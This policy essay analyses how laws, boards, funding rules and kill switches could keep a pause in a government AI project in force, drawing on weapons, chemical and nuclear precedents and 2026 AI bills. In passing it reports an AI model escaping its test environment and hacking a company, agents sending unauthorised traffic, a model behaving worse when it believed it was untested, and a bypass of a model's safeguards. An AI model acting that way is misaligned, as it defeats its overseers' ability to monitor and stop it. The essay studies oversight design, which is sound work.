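In all four cases the programme stops by default, but under Nunn-McCurdy this has done little to end weapons programmes. Nunn-McCurdy seems to differ from the other three in two ways. Its default takes effect only after 60 days, so the programme keeps running while officials prepare the certificate. The programme's owner can also prevent the stop without persuading anyone outside the department.

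American chemical regulation shows how much the default matters when a separate body does the review. From 1976 a company that wanted to make a new chemical had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency, and could go ahead if the agency did not act within 90 days. In 2016 Congress reversed the default and required the agency to reach a finding first. Within months the backlog had roughly doubled, to about 600 chemicals, and the Government Accountability Office later found that the agency completed fewer than a tenth of its reviews within 90 days. Companies reasonably complained that harmless products were stuck. But under the old rule few people had noticed when the overworked agency let chemicals through by default.

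Whether a project should stop or continue by default when reviewers run out of time depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose an accident would do 1,000 units of harm, a needless delay would do 5, and the reviewers would catch a dangerous project if they had time to finish. When they run out of time, the expected harm is 1,000 times the probability that the project is dangerous if it continues, and 5 times the probability that it is safe if it stops. Stopping is the better default if the probability of danger is above about 0.5%. This threshold does not depend on how often the reviewers run out of time, since that affects both expected harms equally.

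Defaults also change how people behave before the deadline. If a programme continues when reviewers miss their deadline, its managers gain by submitting evidence late. If it stops, managers have a strong reason to submit evidence promptly, but reviewers come under pressure to approve work they have not properly examined. In the chemicals case, political appointees promised to clear the queue and did so within months.

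Reviewers need evidence whether the law's default is to stop a programme or to continue it. In the summer of 2026, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board told Congress that it still could not get unredacted reports, schedules of highly hazardous activities or operational databases, even though Congress had strengthened its right to information in 2019 (Neugeboren, 2026, *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access*). A default of stopping would have given officials a reason to release this information.

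### When approval becomes routine

Repeated approval tends to become a formality. From 1985, American law allowed aid to Pakistan only if the president certified each year that Pakistan did not have a nuclear bomb. Presidents Reagan and Bush signed every year while Pakistan was helping to drive the Soviet army out of Afghanistan, despite mounting evidence of a bomb programme. Certification had come to depend on whether the United States needed Pakistan, and Bush first refused it in October 1990, more than a year after the last Soviet troops had left.

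Defence secretaries' certificates for expensive weapons have become routine in much the same way. The yearly assessments of the nuclear arsenal have also become routine, but that routine protects the halt in nuclear testing, because officials have to say only that nothing needs to change. A new administration that wanted a different answer would have to persuade or replace several senior scientists who have given the same answer for three decades.

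Officials tend to continue whatever they can without an argument. If a law requires them to certify every six months that a halted programme is still dangerous, one distracted or compliant official can end the halt by not signing. If it instead requires them to certify that the programme is safe before it restarts, the halt continues when officials are distracted, though a compliant official can still end it by signing.

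Repeating the review each year is also useful because it might catch a danger that appeared after the first approval. Reviews are most likely to become routine when reviewers always see the same kind of evidence and have never refused approval. The law can reduce this risk by requiring reviewers to publish their reasons, which the Pentagon does only in part. It can also make a refusal lead to a limited delay instead of cancellation, since a defence secretary who must choose between signing and ending a $140 billion missile programme will sign.

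### The AI bills of 2026

The US government can already stop some AI models by order. In June 2026 the Commerce Department placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said the government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. The controls applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported that the department lifted the controls later that month. Like the pathogen pauses, the controls were imposed and lifted without a vote.

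Members of Congress have proposed several stricter requirements for programmes to stop for review. None had become law by early December 2026, and any bill that has not passed lapses when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

The proposal with the most powerful sponsors is a Senate draft by John Thune, the Republican majority leader, his fellow Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. It would require AI companies to design their most advanced models to prevent catastrophic risks, and would let the government block the release of a model it judged unsafe. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, reported that federal courts would have a role in any attempt to block a release. The commerce secretary might also gain the power to demand proof that companies were taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators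 Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

If a model can be released unless the government objects, officials would have to gather evidence about one that the company knows far better. By mid-September the senators had not settled how much power the government would have and had published no text (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). By the end of that month the talks had stalled, and Cruz told Everett and Gold that any committee vote would have to wait for the weeks between the November election and the new Congress (2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

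Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a House bill in July, days after an OpenAI model escaped from its test environment and hacked another company. The bill would allow the Department of Homeland Security to order a company to shut down or limit a model in an emergency, such as a loss of control, with fines of up to $20 million a day for refusing. Companies would also have to build in a way to shut their models down. A model could run without prior approval until an official decided that it was dangerous. Lieu was still seeking support for the bill in mid-September.

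A bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would reverse the default by pausing development of the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then need federal approval to deploy such systems. The bill would also permanently ban superintelligence. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, thought it was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. If it did pass, a president could end the pause by appointing a secretary who quickly wrote weak rules, or extend it by leaving the rules unwritten.

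Another proposal would give an AI Safety Board 45 days' access to a model. The most important detail in any rule like this is whether the company must wait if the review isn't finished by the deadline. If it can go ahead anyway, the rule works like the old one for chemicals. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal have proposed that the Energy Department test advanced models for dangers, including loss of control.

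All of these bills face political opposition. President Trump wrote in September that the only control AI needed was a strong and smart president (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026, *Thune sees role for Congress on AI*). Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House, said that a moratorium would make the country lose its lead over China. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no bill with enough support to advance, let alone to override a veto.

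### Would any of them bind the government?

Lieu and Moran's bill concerns orders to companies, and the Senate draft also puts its duties on companies. The Senate draft would let officials block only the release of a model. A government that trained a model for its own spies or soldiers might never release it, so that power might never apply.

The Sanders bill comes closer, because it would pause development as well as deployment. Whether it would apply to a federal laboratory depends on how it defines who must stop. In a 2019 patent case involving the Postal Service, the Supreme Court held that a law about a "person" normally excludes the federal government unless Congress indicates otherwise. So a ban on training by "any person" would probably let a federal project continue. Even if the bill did cover federal projects, the secretary who approved a project would answer to the same president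 as its managers.

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill has a similar weakness. The Energy Department owns the weapons laboratories and leads the Genesis Mission, so it is a likely choice to run a state AI project, and it would then be testing its own models.

The 1992 amendment avoided the problem by forbidding tests "by the United States". Congress later added a stricter rule for tests in the atmosphere, which forbids the government to spend money from any Act on conducting them or even on keeping the ability to do so. That rule needs no yearly renewal and has no exception for foreign tests. Officials who knowingly spend money that Congress has forbidden them to spend may be committing a crime, but prosecutors who answer to the president would have to bring the case, and they have apparently never brought one.

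## Which of these devices would protect a pause in a state AI project?

As far as the public knows, no government has yet had to pause a project that trains frontier AI models, so any answer has to draw on published plans and on how governments have treated other programmes. The fullest plan is in Hastings-Woodhouse's *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025). She imagines that the US government has taken direct control of building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people in every intellectual field. She takes no position on whether the government should do this.

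### A plan for stopping a state project

Each model would have to pass four review checkpoints, where the project stops by default. The first comes before pre-training, the long computation in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. The second comes before post-training, when engineers adapt the model to particular tasks and add safety features. The third comes before the project's own staff use the model, for instance to speed up research. The fourth comes before each increase in the model's access to systems, data or computing power.

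At each checkpoint, the technical teams would present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the next step is safe enough. Critics would not have to prove that it is dangerous. American nuclear regulators similarly require reactor designers to show that they expect a large core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years. Hastings-Woodhouse admits that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's, and concludes that a project that kept to this standard would probably have to pause.

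A supermajority of the board would have to approve each step, though she does not say how large it should be. Suppose the board has five members, each with a 30% chance of wrongly approving a dangerous step and a 10% chance of wrongly refusing a safe one. If approval takes three votes, the board approves a dangerous step 16% of the time. If it takes four, the board approves a dangerous step only 3% of the time, but it refuses a safe step 8% of the time instead of 1%. These figures assume that members make their mistakes independently. In practice they would all read the same safety case, and a misleading one could fool most of them at once.

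Between checkpoints, any technician who suspected an extreme danger could halt a training run by asking a point of contact, a senior colleague who would have to carry out the request. The point of contact would stay away from the model so that it could not persuade them not to halt the run. The technician might have an hour to justify the halt to the project's safety monitors, and a credible warning would reach the board and a senior official within several more hours. Longer halts would need approval from more senior people.

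The president could also order an immediate halt. He would have to go through the same point of contact, because the data centres would have no outside connection, for security, and so could not be switched off remotely. He could not order the project to restart. If lower levels had not settled the matter, the board would decide whether to resume, and Hastings-Woodhouse gives resuming after a pause as an example of a decision that needs a supermajority.

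The board's members would be appointed in the same way as those of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The president would nominate experts, the Senate would confirm them, and a law would limit how many could come from one party. Unlike the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, the new board could give binding orders. But Hastings-Woodhouse wrote her plan nine months before the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, and it does not cover how members could be removed. A president who could not order the board to end the pause could now probably dismiss the members who refused.

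The plan also exists only on paper. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who Can Say No?* that a stop authority nobody has used or tested is "a claim, not a fact". Three of the four work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have a stake in the subject. They were writing mainly about AI companies, but their point also holds for governments. The Swiss financial regulator had broad powers over Credit Suisse and had expressed concerns about it for years, yet it never used its strongest powers before the bank collapsed in 2023.

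A state project could test its ability to pause by stopping a real training run without warning twice a year while outside observers time how long the stop takes. Each test would waste some hours of computing, but it would also show staff that people who stop a run do not lose their jobs. Staff might doubt this if the first halt came during a crisis.

Rosenbacke and colleagues want emergency stops to be short, with only an independent body able to extend them. Under that rule, a run would resume if the body failed to meet in time. A state project would be safer if the halt stayed in force until the body voted to end it.

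### Who could stop a joint project?

Most existing rules give little guidance on stopping AI and less on restarting it. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a law professor's survey of forty sets of AI rules in the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, found only seven with binding requirements on stopping. None fully explained when a system may resume.

The US government's order against two Anthropic models in June 2026 shows how officials improvise without such rules. They never published the order or its legal basis. Anthropic restored access in stages, and the last restrictions on its public model ended on 1 July, after the company had trained a filter to block the method of bypassing its safeguards. It was sensible to restart in stages, based on evidence, but no published rule required it.

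Several plans for international projects do specify who could stop them. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, proposes a venture of the United States and eight allies. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, enough to win any ordinary decision alone. Deploying a model would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. The plan does not list starting a training run as a major decision, so the United States could probably restart a paused run alone, as long as it followed a safety policy approved by two-thirds of the votes.

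But half of the project's computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of all nine countries would have access to kill switches in the data centres. Forethought proposes the switches to stop the United States from seizing the project, but they could also enforce a pause. An American president facing an election might win a vote to end the pause and still have to persuade eight foreign leaders not to shut down the data centres. Those leaders would mostly face elections at other times, so they would feel less pressure to show results before the American one.

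*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) suggests a gentler version, in which a joint project could halt temporarily if any member country had serious concerns about the next phase. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would instead set limits on AI development through a technical body that could act quickly. But any member of the executive council, which would begin with the United States and China, could veto the body's decisions, so a member that wanted to continue could block a new limit alone.

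### Three decisions that elections affect differently

A pause in a state AI project could be an emergency halt, a refusal to approve the next step, or a halt lasting months, and a government under electoral pressure would attack each differently.

An emergency halt might be over before any minister heard about it, so electoral pressure works beforehand, through what staff expect. A technician who knows the president has promised a new model by the autumn will hesitate to stop a run because of a suspicion. Staff may also fail to understand what they see. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that OpenAI's engineers noticed unauthorised traffic from the company's AI agents in May 2026 but did not grasp its wider significance until an audit in July. Perez adds that a capable AI agent, unlike a train, may work against the people trying to stop it.

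A board that refuses to approve the next step does so on a date known in advance, so ministers have weeks to lobby it, change its threshold or replace its members. If they fail, they suffer a visible defeat on a single day. Pressure from an approaching election is most intense at this point.

When a halt lasts for months, the losses from it grow every week while people forget the danger that prompted it. Repeated voting is a particular problem. If the project applies every month to the board that has a 3% chance of approving a dangerous step, and members judge each application afresh, the chance that at least one of ten applications succeeds is just over one in four. The true figure would be lower because members would remember their earlier reasons, but ministers' efforts to change their minds would push it back up. The law should therefore forbid a new vote unless the project brings new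 evidence.

Elections may favour continuing a state AI project even though many voters are afraid of AI. In September 2026, five weeks before congressional elections, President Trump signed a voluntary accord on AI safety with the heads of leading AI companies. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) describes the meeting as an attempt to address Americans' fears of the technology, and reports opposition to new data centres from supporters of both parties. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to read the auditor's reports, but the accord gave no one the power to stop any work.

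Two weeks earlier, Trump had rejected an AI slowdown two days after the heads of several AI companies asked for one, according to *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026). Basu (2026) writes in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump increasingly treats American dominance in AI as central to his legacy, which gives him another reason to build.

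### A refused training run ten months before an election

In a hypothetical case, a federal laboratory is ready to train its next model in January of a presidential election year. Training needs approval from four of the five members of a safety board. Three approve, but two refuse because the previous model behaved worse when it did not think it was being tested. The president's party wants to present the new model before the election in early November. Training takes four months and preparing the launch takes another, so training has to begin by early June.

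The government therefore has five months to reverse the refusal. It can also claim, accurately, that most of the board agrees with it.

Suppose the laboratory is an **arm's-length agency** with ARIA's legal position, and the board is part of the agency. A minister could use the national security power to start the run that week without telling the public. The chief executive might resign in protest, but secrecy laws could prevent her from saying why. If the laboratory were in DARPA's position, an ordinary order would be enough to start the run.

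Multi-year funding alone would not protect a pause, because the board could only advise. The president could order the training run to begin, and the laboratory would pay for it from money it already holds. An annual budget would be little better. Congress has usually voted the year's money by January, and the run would be over before it votes again in the autumn. Congress could use funding to stop a run within the year only if the law required a separate vote for each training run.

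**A board that the president can dismiss.** The protection depends on the wording of the voting rule. If the law requires approval from four-fifths of the members in office, the president can get it the same day by dismissing the two who refused. If it requires four votes, he must also wait for the Senate to confirm a new member, which might take two months if the Senate is friendly and might never happen if it is hostile.

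**A board with removal protection.** The United States probably could not create such a board, but Britain could. A British government with a comfortable majority could still overrule it by passing an Act in a week or two. Waiting for members to retire would be slower. If one of the five seats fell vacant each year, the chance that a member who had refused would leave within the five months would be about one in six. Ministers might also move the project to another body if the law gave the board power over a named laboratory instead of over any large state training run.

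**A statutory gate that stops by default** would forbid spending on a training run whenever the previous model has failed a stated test. No official could approve the run. Congress would have to change the law, which normally takes 60 votes in the Senate. If the law instead let the energy secretary open the gate with a certificate, as the Nunn-McCurdy law does for weapons, the president would tell the secretary to sign, and the run could start the next day. An amendment to a spending bill, like the one that halted nuclear tests, could also end a pause, but the next regular deadline for spending bills would be 30 September, too late for this election.

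| Device | Who can reverse the refusal | By what act | How fast | How publicly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm's-length agency | One minister | National security direction | Days | Perhaps never |
| Multi-year money | The president | Order to begin | A day | No announcement needed |
| Removable board, four-fifths of those in office | The president | Two dismissals | A day | The dismissals would soon come out, the reason might not |
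| Removable board, four votes | The president and the Senate | Two dismissals and a confirmation | Two months or more | Public vote |
| Protected board (Britain) | A majority in Parliament | Short Act | A week or two | Public debate |
| Gate that an official can open | The energy secretary | Certificate | A day | Only if the law requires publication |
| Gate with a fixed test | Congress and the president | New law | Probably months | Public, except for any classified annex |

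Only the four-vote board and the gate with a fixed test might protect the pause until June, because both require the president to persuade people he cannot dismiss.

### Which combinations would hold?

Two devices protect a pause better than one only if the government has to overcome both to restart the project. Giving an arm's-length agency several years of funding makes a pause less secure, because a minister can then order the agency to resume work without a vote, and the agency already has the money to do so. This arrangement is close to ideal for slow research, but a project paused under it would be the easiest to restart.

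Combining the four-vote board with a separate vote in Congress on money for each training run works much better than the board alone. The Senate can confirm a new board member with a simple majority, but most spending bills need 60 votes. A president whose party held 53 seats could replace the members who refused to approve a run, but would still need seven senators from outside the party to fund it. However, a party can pass some spending with a simple majority through a special budget procedure called reconciliation. The law would also have to forbid the laboratory from paying for a run with other funds.

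Adding the fixed test does little to restrain Congress, since the same senators would vote on it. But it restrains a board that the president has filled with allies, because they could not approve a run while the previous model's failing result stood. The test cannot replace the board, since it covers only the dangers its designers expected.

The law could also bar new board members from voting, until after the next election, on any training run the board refused before they joined. The president then could not get the run launched before the election by dismissing members. American courts might treat the rule as removal protection under another name, so it would be unwise to depend on it.

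With the first three devices in place, the government in the scenario would have to dismiss two members, win a confirmation, change or satisfy the test, and pass a spending bill, all by early June. It could succeed if its party held both houses of Congress and some of the opposition agreed. In that case, most elected politicians would have publicly chosen to continue the project, and no ordinary law is likely to stop them.

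The government could get round a pause more easily in two ways. The project could call the new run a continuation of the old one and keep post-training the previous model until it was far more capable. Hastings-Woodhouse's checkpoints would catch this only if the board also had to approve large amounts of extra computing on an existing model, however the project described it. The president could also order the run in defiance of the law. Prosecutors generally have five years to bring a charge, so a later administration could pursue the officials who spent the forbidden money, but the president could pardon them first. The companies that supply the chips and run the laboratory would have more to fear, because they would want contracts from the next government too.

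A rule strict enough to protect a refused approval would be too strict for emergency halts. If clearing a false alarm always took four votes, technicians would be reluctant to raise alarms. The safety monitors could end a halt within its first three days if they signed a written explanation, and after that only the board could end it.

### If a rival does not pause

Trump refuses a slowdown mainly because of China. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, reports that Trump regards AI leadership as central to the competition between the United States and China. A board that halts an American project might only give the lead to a government with fewer scruples.

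Whether that is a good reason to continue depends on how far ahead the project is. Suppose a severe accident would do 1,000 units of harm and losing the lead would do 200. A pause that lowers the chance of an accident by two percentage points prevents 20 units of harm on average, so it is worthwhile unless it raises the chance of losing the lead by more than ten points. A three-month pause would hardly raise it that much for a project with a year's lead, but might for one only weeks ahead. The case for pausing is weaker if the rival then trains an equally dangerous model, because some of the risk has only moved abroad. These numbers are illustrative, but the objection is much stronger against a long pause than a short one.

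A project that is losing the race, or believes it is, will take more risks. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that several Manhattan Project scientists later blamed false estimates of German and Soviet progress for the project's lack of caution. She would have a body separate from the teams building AGI track rivals, because the builders have an interest in exaggerating the threat. A law that let a rival's progress end a pause would need to name that body and require it to publish a finding. The 1992 law on nuclear tests did not name such a body or require a published finding.

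She would also have the United States tell China about a serious pause, show verifiable evidence of the danger and propose a treaty, which would require ways to check that China had paused too. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes preventing oversized training runs by controlling chips, computing clusters and their supply chains. But Hastings-Woodhouse cites a finding that controls built into chips might take several years to develop. Trump rejected calls for cooperation in October 2026, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). For now, a long American pause would have to depend on intelligence reports and a lead large enough that the country could give some of it up. Voters rather than a safety board should decide how much of the lead to risk, which is a good reason to let the legislature override the board.

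### If nobody hears about the override

A government loses votes for overriding a pause only if the public finds out. The public noticed at once when Anthropic withdrew its models in June 2026, but a secret training run has no customers to notice when it stops or restarts. Congress itself has hidden exceptions in a classified annex, as it did for parts of Total Information Awareness.

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that secrecy should cover the contents of a decision record but never its existence. If somebody overrode a warning, the public summary would name that person. For a state AI project, the law could forbid a restart until the government had published one line giving the date, the step and the official who approved it. This would tell rivals that the project had resumed, but they might learn that anyway. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests tracking Chinese projects by their data centres'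 electricity use, and China could do the same to American ones.

A president willing to break the law could skip the notice as well. Staff would then be the last safeguard, and they would need somewhere lawful to report the violation. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a dissent channel with a representative who would keep them anonymous. She warns that existing whistleblower law might not cover their reports, partly because it requires a "substantial and specific danger", and AI experts rarely agree on how likely or how near a danger is.

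### If the board is wrong

Under the four-vote rule, two mistaken members can stop a safe and valuable project, and on the figures above they would do so about once in twelve attempts. The remedy is a written refusal that says what evidence would change their minds. If the project supplies that evidence, the board votes again, so most mistakes delay the project by a few months. If the board refuses regardless of the evidence, the legislature can overrule it.

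A captured board that approves everything is harder to detect. Few people can judge a safety case for a frontier model, and many of them have worked, or hope to work, for the organisations that build such models. Rosenbacke and colleagues point to the Boeing 737 MAX, whose manufacturer did some of the safety checking for the regulator. Two crashes of the airliner killed 346 people. Rosenbacke and colleagues judge a supervisor's independence by who can dismiss the supervisor and who pays the supervisor's pension. In a state project, the government could easily do both.

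Congress can at least fund the board separately from the laboratory and bar members from working there for some years after they leave the board. Rosenbacke and colleagues also propose that supervisors record their decisions not to act, so that reviewers can examine them later. These records matter most for a board that has never refused anything, since the lack of refusals might mean that the project was safe or that nobody was checking.

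### If voters want the opposite

If a candidate wins the election by promising to close the project, devices that keep a pause in force should not get in her way, because they restrict only decisions to start or resume. In Hastings-Woodhouse's plan, the president could halt the project on her first day in office, and no board could make her continue. The obstacles would be the devices that protect research: a large reserve of no-year money, long contracts with cancellation penalties, and an agency head she could not direct.

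The candidate might instead win by promising to resume the project. The new government would then end the pause by passing a law, replacing the board's members, or both. Voters who have heard the board's reasons and reject them are entitled to get their way, and a board that could hold out against them for years would be very hard to defend. The pause would have lasted ten months, and voters, rather than a president who wanted a launch before the election, would have decided whether to end it.
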